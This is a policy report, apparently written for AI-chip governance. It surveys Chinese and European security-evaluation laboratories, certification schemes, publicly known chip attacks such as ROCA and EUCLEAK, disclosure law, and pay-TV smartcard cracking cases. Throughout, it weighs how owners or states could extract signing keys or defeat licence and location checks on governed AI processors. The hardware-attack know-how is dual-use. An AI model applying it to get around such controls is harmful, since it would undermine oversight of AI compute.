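China evaluates the security of IT products under GB/T 18336, a national standard that adopts the Common Criteria. Companies follow it voluntarily unless another rule or a customer requires it. The part that covers assurance, *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024), replaced the 2015 edition on 1 November 2024.

Two bodies certify products, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) and the China Cybersecurity Review Technology and Certification Center (CCRC). According to CNITSEC's white paper *信息技术产品分级评估业务白皮书* (2017), written under the 2015 edition, CNITSEC accepts smartcards and chips as well as firewalls, databases and operating systems. It grades them from EAL1 to EAL7, the Common Criteria scale for how thoroughly evaluators examine a product as a whole.

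From EAL4 upwards, the applicant must hand over the source code of the product's security functions. From EAL3, evaluators also inspect the developer's site when the work is about 70 per cent complete. A routine evaluation takes about 20 working days at EAL1 and 120 at EAL5. The 120 days cover the whole evaluation, including the documents, so they are not directly comparable with ENISA's figure of three person-months for testing a smartcard chip.

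CNITSEC describes its penetration tests as a search for "obvious" weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in the product's expected environment. That is a much lower standard than AVA_VAN.5. But the description covers every level from a basic firewall check upwards, and evaluators probably go further at the higher levels.

The Chinese system also has one organisation, CNITSEC, both evaluate and certify products, jobs that the European system separates. CNITSEC's own staff evaluate the product, a panel of experts reviews their report, and CNITSEC then issues a certificate that lasts three years. A Chinese state body therefore already holds the laboratory's files, whereas a European government might have to ask a company for such files.

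CNITSEC is responsible for vulnerability analysis as well as certification. Its *China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center* (2017), which describes its mandate from the central government, lists vulnerability analysis first among its duties. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, concluded in 2017 that CNITSEC was part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If so, China's certification body belongs to an intelligence service, as Spain's does.

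This access would help the Chinese state find flaws in products that companies submit for certification. It would help much less against an American AI processor whose maker had never applied for certification.

### Why a Chinese chipmaker used a Dutch laboratory

CNITSEC advertises its service as internationally recognised, but the white paper's only support for this is that the standard and methods are international. China does not belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members include Australia, Canada and France (Common Criteria Portal, *Members of the CCRA*) and accept one another's certificates up to a fairly low level. A Chinese chipmaker that wants a certificate its foreign customers will accept therefore has to get one abroad.

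The Dutch scheme certified two products from CEC Huada, part of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, in May 2024 and January 2026, according to sec-certs. Sec-certs also lists SGS Brightsight in Delft as the evaluator of one of them, a secure chip called the CIU9872B_01, at EAL6 with an added requirement for fixing flaws. EAL6 includes AVA_VAN.5, so Brightsight presumably considered invasive attacks and found none that worked and scored below 31 points.

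The certificate is good evidence that a Chinese state-owned company can design a chip to resist strong physical attacks, but only indirect evidence about attack skills. Designers who build meshes and sensors need to know how attackers get past them, and a chipmaker would be foolish to pay for an evaluation at this level without first testing its own chip. CEC Huada therefore probably has, or can hire, people who understand invasive attacks. But the certificate does not identify them, and the attacks it covers took place in the Netherlands.

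### The Bank Card Test Center

The Bank Card Test Center (BCTC) in Beijing, whose company name is Beijing Unionpay Card Technology, has the most foreign approvals of any Chinese laboratory. It opened its first laboratory in 1998. According to its GlobalPlatform profile, *Beijing Unionpay Card Technology Co., Ltd*, it tests the functions and security of payment products "from chips and smart cards to acceptance devices and systems". It lists accreditations from China's central bank, UnionPay, Mastercard and EMVCo, which manages the international standards for chip payments.

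A laboratory can have EMVCo's approval for one kind of work and not another. Functional tests check that a card and a terminal communicate correctly, and BCTC is approved to test both. Security evaluation is a separate category with its own subdivisions. The table compares the 2026 entries of two laboratories in China with those of four in Europe.

| Laboratory | Country | EMVCo recognition for security evaluation |
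|---|---|---|
| Applus (Barcelona) | Spain | Chips, platforms, cards and mobile payment software |
| CEA-Leti | France | Chips, platforms and cards |
| Thales | France | Chips, platforms, cards and complete mobile payment products |
| TÜViT | Germany | Chips, platforms and cards |
| BCTC | China | Mobile payment software; provisional for complete products |
| atsec (Shanghai) | China | Mobile payment software, provisional |

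EMVCo's entry for BCTC thus covers software-based payments, such as a phone app that acts as a bank card, but not the security of the chip in a plastic card. Evaluating payment apps doesn't require a focused ion beam (FIB). EMVCo does recognize Thales and TÜViT for evaluating chips.

This is consistent with BCTC's claim to test chip security, because BCTC could do that work under its Chinese accreditations. If so, outsiders have less information about the work, since neither the profile nor EMVCo's entry describes the attacks, equipment or results involved.

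Its other approvals relate more closely to hardware. PCI SSC, the card industry's security standards body, lists BCTC in *PCI Recognized Laboratories* among the laboratories that assess payment terminals and hardware security modules. This work should give BCTC's staff experience with tamper switches and sensors, though not necessarily with attacks on the chips inside. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, has accredited BCTC's Shenzhen branch for security and biometric tests, according to the alliance's *Beijing Unionpay Card Technology Co., Ltd. Shenzhen Branch*.

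GlobalPlatform (2025) accredited BCTC to evaluate trusted execution environments, and this may be the approval most relevant to AI processors. These environments are protected areas of a device's main processor where sensitive programs run separately from the ordinary operating system. A governed AI chip might check its licence in a similar area. But many attacks on such environments use software, so the accreditation suggests that BCTC could look for flaws in the licensing code, not that it could read a wire inside the processor.

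### Institutes under the industry ministry

Several other laboratories belong to research institutes under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The best documented is the terminal laboratory of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In *Build a CRA security compliance system to escort enterprises to go overseas*, the laboratory says it can test products for CCRC certification and has evaluated hundreds of products, including chips. Most of the examples in CAICT's *CTTL Terminal Labs has been authorized by GP for SESIP certification* are consumer goods, such as smartphones, headsets and smart bracelets.

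Its clearest chip project is for Sanechips, the chip subsidiary of the telecoms company ZTE. In December 2023 a Sanechips product passed Level 2 of PSA Certified, a scheme for the chips in connected devices. CAICT's *CTTL Terminal Labs helps chip products pass PSA Level 2 certification* presents this as proof that the chip's protection had reached the "international leading level". That is an exaggeration, because Level 2 mainly covers software attacks and the next level adds physical ones.

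The Dutch certifier TrustCB certifies products under the EUCC and several private schemes, and it licenses laboratories. It has licensed CAICT for the first two levels of PSA Certified and of SESIP, the scheme for connected devices in which Brightsight works. BCTC has a provisional licence for the first three levels of both. It has passed TrustCB's checks on quality, staff and security but has not yet completed a trial evaluation. A laboratory can keep a provisional licence indefinitely if it passes a yearly audit and pays its fees. SGS Brightsight and TÜViT hold full licences for the EUCC's "high" assurance level.

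These licences are a poor way to rank laboratories by skill. TrustCB lists only a provisional SESIP licence for France's CEA-Leti, for example, yet EMVCo recognises it for evaluating chips, platforms and cards. Laboratories pay for the licences their customers need, so a Chinese laboratory that works mostly for Chinese banks and phone makers has little reason to buy a European licence, however good its evaluators are.

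Two more institutes do relevant work, but there is less evidence that they attack chips. The China Software Testing Center (CSTC), part of the ministry's CCID group, has a laboratory for testing integrated circuits. In its brochure, CSTC also claims two roles labelled "JY", an abbreviation that usually stands for military use: verifying basic products for a special field and testing equipment for an unnamed department. If "JY" has its usual meaning here, the centre already works for the armed forces, though testing whether a circuit meets its specification is different from extracting its secrets.

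The other institute is CEPREI in Guangzhou, which specialises in the reliability of electronic components. That work involves failure analysis, so CEPREI plausibly has both the instruments and people who can use them on advanced chips. This inference rests on CEPREI's ordinary work and is not evidence that its staff could get past a chip's defences.

### Commercial and university laboratories

Private firms also sell security tests. DPLS Lab in Beijing promotes Common Criteria testing of chips and components to carmakers in a presentation titled *CC 体系下的芯片与零部件安全测试与整车信息安全合规协同* (Bai, 2025). Bai argued that many sensors, devices and chips follow no common security standard and that their designers do not want to spend more on protection. Bai's company has a commercial interest in that argument, but the presentation suggests that demand for security testing in China has spread from bank cards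 to cars, which would give more engineers a reason to learn these skills.

Foreign testing companies also have sites in China, but their listed work there is limited. Applus evaluates chip security in Barcelona, while EMVCo recognizes its Shanghai site for functional tests of payment terminals. The French company FIME also does functional tests in Shenzhen, according to EMVCo. A Chinese customer could not assume that a European firm's local office had the staff or equipment of its main laboratory.

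Some companies publish their hardware attack research. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented *When Flash Reveals Its Secrets* in April at Black Hat Asia, a security conference. It describes a fault-injection attack that exploits how a processor interacts with eMMC, a common type of flash storage. The researchers work for a security subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Telecom, in a team whose research areas include fault injection and reverse engineering.

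This is direct evidence that a state-owned Chinese company employs people who can disturb hardware to defeat its security. By the measures used for the European experiments, however, their work is comparable to the electrical attacks on WooKey and the RP2350, not to Lohrke's work on a 20 nm chip. Someone who can time an electrical disturbance doesn't necessarily know how to thin a processor and aim a laser through its back.

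Basic invasive equipment is cheap to hire. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) gives the following prices in its *Equipment List* (2024), converted here at 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to one US dollar.

| Service | Price in Hong Kong dollars | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a package by hand | 160 to 920 per device | 21 to 118 |
| Etching away a layer | 150 to 320 per layer | 19 to 41 |
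| Probing station | 800 an hour | 103 |
| Active probe arm | 350 an hour | 45 |
| Labour | 400 an hour | 51 |

Eight hours at the probing station with one active probe arm and a member of staff would cost about US$1,590. That would be enough to measure signals on an old chip with large wires, but a customer probing a current AI processor would also need a focused ion beam (FIB).

### The trade in "chip decryption"

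China has an open trade in copying the programs from other companies' microcontrollers. Sellers call it chip decryption (芯片解密), although the program may not be encrypted and the usual task is to bypass a setting that blocks access to the memory. A typical customer might want to copy a competitor's product or repair equipment whose maker no longer exists.

The advertisements name specific chips. ReversePCB's *Chip Unlock* features STMicroelectronics' STM32 chips and its simpler STM8 series. Alibaba Cloud's *IC decryption stm32f401/410/411/412 Chip decryption single-chip microcomputer cracked* offers to extract programs from four STM32 models, with no charge if the seller fails. That promise suggests some confidence, but a seller can make it safely by turning down any chip it doesn't already know how to read.

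Customers look for these firms openly. An engineer asked for the name of a large decryption company on TI E2E, the Chinese support forum of the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. Someone replied that the manufacturer's own forum was perhaps not the right place to look for people to crack its products.

Few advertisements give a price. Hackaday's *Need to Dump a Protected STM32F0x* (2023) put the cost of having a Chinese firm open a chip and read it with "a fancy machine" at a few thousand dollars, but it mentioned this only in passing, so the figure is a rough guide. The article was about a way for hobbyists to read the same kind of chip with a Raspberry Pi Pico, a board that costs a few dollars. A customer who pays a laboratory's price may therefore be buying convenience, and the laboratory may not need to open the chip.

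Independent researchers have confirmed that the protection on these chips is weak. *Shedding too much Light on a Microcontroller's Firmware Protection*, a 2017 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, reports one attack on the STM32F0 that required opening the package to expose the die, and another that used only the chip's debugging connection. *An Interesting Find* (carlossless, March 2026) describes a ready-made "decryptor" for the STM32 family. The decryptor read all 128 kilobytes of an STM32F205's program memory correctly, then continued past the end and filled the rest of the file with blank data. That result makes the advertised service believable, although it does not show that any particular seller can deliver it.

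Chinese-made alternatives have had similar problems. By 2020 several companies, including China's GigaDevice, were selling replacements for the popular STM32F1, and Obermaier (2020) questioned whether their security features worked as well as the original's. Researchers at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies later bypassed the read-out protection on GigaDevice's GD32 chips (PT SWARM, *GigaVulnerability*). More than one manufacturer's chips of this class are weak, which helps explain how code extraction can be a routine service.

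The trade is much weaker evidence about secure chips. An ordinary microcontroller locks its memory but usually has no mesh over its wiring and few sensors to detect an attack. A certified smartcard chip normally has both, and its evaluators have already tried the common attacks on it.

The customers' aims also differ. Someone who copies a product needs the program from only one sample and can usually accept losing that sample, whereas the owner of governed AI chips would want thousands of processors to keep working.

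Code extraction could still matter if a control depended on a cheap microcontroller. AI servers contain these chips to manage functions such as power and cooling. If a designer put part of a licence check in one, a decryption firm might be able to read its program for a few thousand dollars and show the owner how the check worked.

### Which laboratories the state can direct

The Chinese government can direct CNITSEC and the industry ministry's institutes, which report to it. It also controls China Telecom and China Electronics Corporation, so it can influence what their subsidiaries work on. BCTC's relationship to the government is less clear from its approvals alone. Its name connects it to UnionPay, the national card network, and the central bank accredits it, which gives the authorities considerable influence over it, whoever owns its shares.

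Private laboratories have legal duties to help the Chinese state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and allows intelligence agencies to request the help they need. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies lawfully collect data for national security or criminal investigations. China's vulnerability-reporting rules also give the state information about flaws.

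These duties would apply to DPLS and Wintech Nano, and probably to the Chinese sites of foreign companies such as MSScorps. A government request could cover a laboratory's files on a customer's chip, or the time of an engineer who can use a FIB, but it would not give a laboratory skills it lacks. Neither law mentions attacking chips, and their existence does not show that any laboratory has received such a request.

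For a company that wanted to unlock its own AI chips, the government's attitude would matter more than these laws. The company cannot compel an intelligence agency to help. But if the government wanted the controls defeated, it could bring together CEC Huada's knowledge of chip defences, CNITSEC's vulnerability analysts and a failure-analysis laboratory's instruments. Nothing in these organisations' certificates, brochures or company reports shows them working together on such a project.

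A state laboratory that attacks chips for intelligence purposes would have no reason to seek EMVCo's recognition or advertise its prices, so a Chinese laboratory's absence from a foreign list is weak evidence about the government's own capability. It is better evidence about what an ordinary Chinese company could buy, because a commercial laboratory with a strong record against certified chips would normally want customers to know.

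## What broken certified chips show about evaluation and disclosure

A certificate records what one laboratory tried, so a good way to judge the laboratories is by the flaws outsiders later find in products they passed. Outsiders found two serious flaws, ROCA (made public in 2017) and EUCLEAK (2024), in cryptographic software that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software had passed Common Criteria evaluations. Neither attack was invasive, so these cases are better evidence of how thoroughly the laboratories search than of how well they use a focused ion beam (FIB).

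### ROCA

Infineon's software generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. If the primes are random enough, nobody can work them out from the product. A small chip takes a long time to find large primes, so Infineon used a shortcut in which every prime had the form

p = c × M + (65537^a mod M)

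Here M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and the chip chose only c and a at random. Each secret prime in a 2048-bit key is 1,024 bits long, but c and a together supply only about 300 bits of randomness. That is still far too much to guess directly, but the formula let an attacker guess part of the information about a prime and calculate the rest with a technique that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. ROCA stands for "Return of the Coppersmith Attack".

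The attacker needed a public key and a lot of computing power, but no access to the device. According to *Public disclosure*, a notice from CRoCS, the Czech research group that found the flaw, the attack was practical for commonly used key lengths and affected chips made as early as 2012. The researchers estimated that renting the computing power would cost $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. The longer key would take a single processor core about 141 years, or a thousand cores about seven weeks. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reported that other researchers soon demonstrated a faster method.

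Millions of products contained the flaw, including smartcards, security tokens and the trusted platform modules in computers. Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards, which citizens could use to sign documents and vote online. On 3 November 2017 the government blocked them and began issuing new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials had found no evidence of identity theft. Estonia didn't have to replace most of the cards because they could switch to a different type of signature.

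Infineon replied that its method dated from 2000, that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the software, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The Common Criteria do not cover the inherent strength of cryptographic algorithms, so evaluators may have checked that the chip carried out Infineon's method correctly and kept its secrets from leaking, without checking whether the method was sound. The researchers did not have the source code and noticed the pattern by studying large numbers of keys the chips produced.

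### EUCLEAK

It is harder to blame the scope of the evaluation for EUCLEAK, because the flaw was a side channel, one of the first things a smartcard laboratory should look for. Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab found it in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. To sign a message, the chip picks a new secret number k and calculates

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where d is the private key and the other values, s, h, r and n, are available to anyone checking the signature. An attacker who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get d. Dividing by k took Infineon's chips slightly longer for some values than for others. Roche measured these differences in the chip's electromagnetic radiation and used them to recover k.

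Roche's main target was the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. The equipment cost about $11,000. An attacker needed the device for a few minutes and then about a day to do the calculations. NinjaLab thought further engineering could reduce the calculation time to less than an hour. Developing the attack was much harder than carrying it out. Roche first studied the software on a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, where he could choose the keys himself.

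All YubiKey 5s with firmware older than 5.7 were vulnerable, according to SC Media, and owners could not update the firmware. The flaw also affected a security key made by the Swiss company Swissbit and some of Infineon's trusted platform modules. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rated its severity 4.9 out of 10 because the attacker needed physical possession, specialised equipment and advanced expertise. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, also considered the risk low and turned down some customers who asked for replacements, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

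As with Ledger Donjon's attack on the Tangem card, the need for physical possession would not protect a governed AI chip from its owner. If the chip signed its location reports with the same software, the attack would give the owner the signing key to use in a decoy while leaving the processor working, which invasive methods struggle to do.

The BSI said German identity documents were safe because they did not combine Infineon's chips with the affected software. When a journalist asked, it confirmed that it had issued three new certificates for trusted platform modules with corrected software. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI was still analysing other products, and that the affected products met the security criteria only after the update.

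ENISA's points system supports that view. The estimate below assumes that Roche had no secret information or special samples. It counts his equipment as specialised, although its price is near the cutoff for standard equipment.

| Factor | Identification points | Exploitation points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Expertise | 5 to 7 | 2 to 6 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 to 16 | 9 to 14 |

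The attack would score between 22 and 30 points overall. Even 30 is below the 31 points a chip needs at AVA_VAN.5, so an evaluator who had found the attack should have failed the product.

NinjaLab's publication of its work gave other laboratories a starting point. In late 2024, the consultancy NCC Group received a request to reproduce EUCLEAK, according to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025). Someone who wants a key from a certified chip can therefore ask a commercial firm to repeat a known attack, which is usually much easier than inventing one.

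### How 80 evaluations could miss one flaw

NinjaLab says the EUCLEAK flaw survived about 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. That count does not show that 80 teams independently searched the same code, because the European Commission's rules for the EUCC let a laboratory reuse relevant results from earlier certifications, and a composite evaluation relies on the certificate of the chip underneath. Manufacturers also renew certificates for existing designs. For example, sec-certs lists an Infineon smartcard controller that TÜViT evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 for a certificate in April 2026. The "V7" in the certificate number suggests it is the seventh in a series. This controller may never have contained the flaw, but it shows how one product line can accumulate evaluations.

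If one in ten of the 80 evaluations was a new search, and each new search took the recommended three person-months, the laboratories spent a total of two person-years on these searches, spread over every kind of attack. But Roche could spend as long as he liked on one signature function.

Time is probably only part of the explanation. The evaluators were entitled to see source code that Roche did not have, and anyone reading it could have noticed that the division did not run in constant time. They may have concentrated on another step of the signature, the multiplication of points on a curve, which researchers had attacked more often. Later teams may then have trusted the earlier verdict. If so, the process discouraged even skilled evaluators from rechecking old code.

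Both flaws weaken the assurance that a certificate would give about a governed AI chip, but neither is a reason to think that these laboratories are bad at invasive work. A team that overlooked a timing difference could still be excellent at exposing a wire under a protective mesh. The flaws also suggest that an attacker should try cheaper methods before hiring a laboratory with a FIB, even on a chip with the highest rating.

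### How long researchers wait

Academic researchers normally tell the manufacturer about a flaw and publish the details after an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Many software researchers allow 90 days. Hardware researchers usually wait longer, as these examples show.

| Flaw | Manufacturer informed | Details published | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mifare Classic | March 2008 | October 2008 | 7 months |
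| Megamos Crypto | November 2012 | August 2015 | 33 months, including a court case |
| ROCA | February 2017 | October 2017 | 8 months |
| EUCLEAK | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4.5 months |

The ROCA researchers agreed in advance to wait eight months before announcing the flaw. They then announced it without its full mathematical details and released the paper about two weeks later, which gave users a short time to check their keys.

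A software company can often send a correction to every customer within days, but a chipmaker may have to change the circuit, manufacture new chips, test them and have them certified again. Raspberry Pi took about a year to release a corrected RP2350, even though it changed only the chip's upper layers. Software inside a chip can also take months to fix. Roche reported EUCLEAK on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed 98 days later, on 26 July, that it had a tested correction.

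Delaying publication longer doesn't help devices that can't receive the fix, because they will still have the flaw when it is published. The manufacturer can only replace them or advise customers how to limit the risk.

Governed AI chips add another difficulty, because an owner who wanted to defeat the controls would refuse to install a fix. The manufacturer would have to force the update, for example by rejecting reports from chips with old firmware. It would also have to revoke any signing keys that owners might already have extracted. Researchers who found such a flaw would probably need to give the manufacturer time to take these steps before publishing, while such owners might be using the same flaw.

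### Two attempts to stop publication

Manufacturers sometimes go to court when they can't agree with researchers on a publication date. The Mifare Classic was a contactless chip used in travel cards and building passes. It had about 80 per cent of the market, and its users included the London and Boston transit systems, according to EDRi's *Dutch University sued to stop publishing research on chip technology* (2008). Its manufacturer, NXP, kept the encryption method secret. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered much of the method by polishing away the chip's layers and photographing the logic gates. A few months later, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the method by studying how the cards communicated, and found a practical attack.

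NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud from publishing. It argued that publication would let criminals break into buildings and travel without paying, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. The court in Arnhem refused on 18 July 2008. It held that freedom of expression protected the article and that a democratic society needs to be able to publish scientific results, according to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008). Silicon Semiconductor quoted the court's view that the damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip, not from the article about it.

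NXP director Fred Rausch complained that the paper would appear before the company could take extra security measures, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). The timing complaint was reasonable, since customers could not replace millions of cards and readers by October. But at least two groups had already studied the cipher, and banning one paper would not have stopped others from continuing.

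An English court reached the opposite result in 2013. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that tells a car whether the right key is present. They had told the chip's manufacturer nine months before they planned to present their paper. Volkswagen asked the High Court to block the paper, warning that a "sophisticated criminal gang" could use it to steal cars, according to ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security*.

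Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction on 25 June 2013, as The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) reported. Volkswagen had offered to allow a shortened version, but the researchers declined, according to Silicon UK. They published the paper in August 2015 with only one sentence removed, after reaching an agreement with the company.

The origin of the secret algorithm was central to the case. The researchers had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a car-key programming tool that had been on sale for several years. They thought the tool's makers had probably obtained the algorithm by "chip slicing", taking the chip apart under a microscope and working out its logic from the transistors, at an estimated cost of about £50,000. The judge accepted that chip slicing could be legal, but he thought the tool more likely depended on confidential information and criticised the researchers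 for not being more careful about its source.

A laboratory that reverse-engineers a governed AI chip would therefore have more legal protection if it could document how it obtained every piece of information than if it started from a leaked layout file. The results also differ partly because both courts gave preliminary rulings, and neither held a full trial on whether publication was lawful.

### What licensed evaluators can reveal

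Unlike an academic, a licensed evaluator normally cannot publish the flaws it finds, because its contract forbids it. It reports them to the company that hired it and to the certification body. The public may never learn about a flaw if the manufacturer repairs the chip before certification or gives up on certifying it. This confidentiality, like that of the expert group JHAS, protects users from criminals but also prevents the public from seeing the evaluators' best work.

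After certification, the EUCC gives most duties to the certificate holder, usually the manufacturer. The holder must publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, and must record and analyse each report. Where applicable, it calculates the attack's difficulty with the points system evaluators use. If the flaw probably means the product no longer qualifies for its certificate, the holder must send an analysis to the certification body or national authority without undue delay.

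The holder must also warn companies whose certified products depend on the flawed one. That rule could have helped Estonia in 2017. Estonian authorities learned about ROCA from the researchers in late August, about seven months after Infineon did.

If the manufacturer can correct the flaw, it proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate; otherwise, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025) gives certificate holders and laboratories guidance on applying these rules. The European Commission amended the scheme in December 2025, including its provisions on keeping certificates up to date. According to a recital on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, changing threats can require a certification body to reassess even an unchanged product.

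These duties have an exception for "residual" vulnerabilities, which only an attacker stronger than the certificate's level could exploit. At AVA_VAN.5, that would include an attack scoring 31 points or more. The product can keep its certificate, and the holder only has to watch for changes that would make the attack easier. A manufacturer could therefore know that a state can extract a key from its AI chip with a FIB and still sell the chip with a valid certificate.

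The public would learn little even about a more serious flaw. ENISA publishes whether a certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn. When a certification body withdraws one, the holder must register any "publicly known and remediated" flaw in a European database or a similar one. The holder need not register a flaw that is still secret or has no remedy. The official records might therefore show that an AI chip had lost its certificate, but not how a laboratory had broken it.

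### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software with a digital connection, whether or not it has a certificate. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, including flaws in products they sold before that date. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. They send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, and must also inform affected users.

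This timetable is much faster than coordinated disclosure, but it starts only when the manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting the flaw. NinjaLab's demonstration on its own YubiKeys would not have started the 24-hour clock, and neither would a university's attack on an AI processor it had bought. Researchers and other outsiders may report a flaw voluntarily.

The Act's definition of exploitation also fits governed AI chips badly. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw in a system "without permission of the system owner". A company that breaks the licence check on its own processors has the owner's permission. The manufacturer could argue that the owner was also deceiving the server that checks location reports, which belongs to someone else, but the definition is plainly aimed at intruders. If it does not cover the owner's attack, the manufacturer would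 not have to report the attack under this rule.

If the rule did apply, it would not make the attack public immediately. Authorities can delay passing on a report for security reasons, and the Act's broader duty to publish details of corrected flaws does not begin until December 2027.

### China's reporting rules

Since 1 September 2021, China has required manufacturers that learn of a flaw in their products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry passes the information to other government cybersecurity bodies. The rules cover hardware as well as software, so an American chipmaker doing business in China might have to tell the Chinese government about a weakness in its licensing controls long before it could fix it.

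The rules also limit what researchers can publish and when. They normally have to wait until the manufacturer offers a remedy, and they may not distribute tools made specifically to exploit a flaw. To publish earlier, they must discuss it with the manufacturer and report to the authorities. Public research is still possible under these conditions, as the China Telecom team's presentation at Black Hat Asia showed.

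Chinese rules bar researchers from disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. A Chinese laboratory that broke an Nvidia processor could therefore tell Nvidia, but could not lawfully tell the US Commerce Department or a university in Europe. The rules encourage but do not require researchers to inform the manufacturer, so the laboratory could also say nothing.

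A consultancy or failure-analysis firm that attacked the chip for its owner could also keep quiet about the attack in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act places its reporting duty on manufacturers, and the EUCC's duties concern certified products and the organisations involved in certifying them. Unless the laboratory's contract or another law required disclosure, the manufacturer might first learn of the attack from its own records, for example if they showed two machines in different places using the same signing key.

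## What court records and known cases show about hiring chip attackers

The best-documented private attacks on a competitor's security chips come from satellite television. In the late 1990s a broadcaster could lose much of its income if pirates copied its smartcards, so the companies that made the cards employed people who knew how to break them. One of these companies, NDS, was controlled by News Corporation and had a laboratory in Haifa, Israel. Several companies sued NDS in the United States, and one case reached a jury. The records of that case show who did the work, what they attacked and which part of the work broke the law.

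### The laboratory in Haifa

Oliver Kömmerling, who co-wrote the 1999 paper on attacking smartcards, said he had consulted for NDS since mid-1996 and had helped set up its Haifa laboratory by early 1997, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (2002). Zetter reported in *Rupert Murdoch Firm Goes on Trial for Alleged Tech Sabotage* (2008) that the laboratory broke a competitor's card in late 1997, after about six months' work with an electron microscope.

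If these dates are right, NDS broke a competitor's chip about a year and a half after hiring a consultant. SemiAnalysis took about as long to build its teardown laboratory in Oregon.

The card came from NagraStar, a joint venture between the satellite broadcaster EchoStar and the Swiss Kudelski Group. Two NDS employees, David Mordinson and Zvi Shkedy, reverse-engineered it and wrote the "Headend Report" on its weaknesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008). If both worked on it full time for six months, they spent one person-year, four times what ENISA recommends for testing a new smartcard chip. The total could be higher, since colleagues may have helped.

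NDS did not deny this work. Its engineers testified that they had found the weakness to learn how to protect NDS's own products, and they denied leaking it, according to Next TV's *Judge Temporarily Halts Echostar-NDS Group Trial, Admonishes CEO*. One of them said he belonged to the company's "Black Hat" squad, according to Next TV's *Judge Urges Settlement In Dish Network Dispute With News Corp. Unit*.

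Accounts differed on how much money such work required. Neil Barrett of the British security firm Information Risk Management said it took extensive trials, sophisticated equipment and "lots of money", according to Dawn's *media giants fight over cable theft charges*. Kömmerling and Kuhn had put the price of second-hand tools at less than $10,000. Both could be right, because months of skilled labour can cost far more than the tools.

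### The Canal+ lawsuit

The French broadcaster Canal+ sued NDS on 11 March 2002, accusing it of corporate espionage and conspiring with criminals, according to Associated Press' *Smart-Card Maker Accuses Rival of Spying* (2002). Canal+ claimed that NDS had extracted the code from Canal+ cards in Haifa and arranged to have it published on a website for television pirates. The complaint described Christopher Tarnovsky, a well-known satellite-television hacker whom NDS had hired, as a central figure in the plot, according to CNN Money's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003).

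Cheap counterfeit cards spread widely in Italy in late 1999 and let viewers watch Telepiù, a Canal+ service with 1.8 million subscribers, without paying for a subscription. Telepiù's pre-tax loss grew from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000. News Corporation, NDS's parent company, owned half of Stream, Telepiù's main Italian competitor, so it had a possible motive to leak the code. But neither the losses nor the motive shows who leaked it.

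Canal+ sued NDS for $1 billion, and NDS called the lawsuit baseless, according to Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*. The US Attorney's office in San Diego also served NDS's American subsidiary with 31 subpoenas, which are demands for evidence rather than criminal charges, according to WARC.

The strongest evidence for Canal+ was an affidavit in which Kömmerling said that NDS had broken the Canal+ card with a method he had taught its engineers, and had then told Tarnovsky to post the code online. Zetter also reported that Tarnovsky told Canal+ he had received the code from Reuven Hazak, NDS's head of security. Tarnovsky reportedly offered to testify but changed his mind, saying he feared for his life and his family.

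No court tested these claims, including the accusation that NDS had leaked Canal+'s code. Canal+'s parent company, Vivendi Universal, sold Telepiù to News Corporation and Telecom Italia, and the parties ended all their litigation as part of the deal. According to TVTechnology's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated*, Canal+ dismissed its case "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again.

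Despite the settlement, Sogecable, a Spanish broadcaster that used Canal+ technology, sued NDS in July 2003. The trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2006. NDS said the claims were without merit. A trial was due in February 2010, according to NDS Group's *Form 10-K* (2008), its annual report to US regulators.

### EchoStar's case and the verdict

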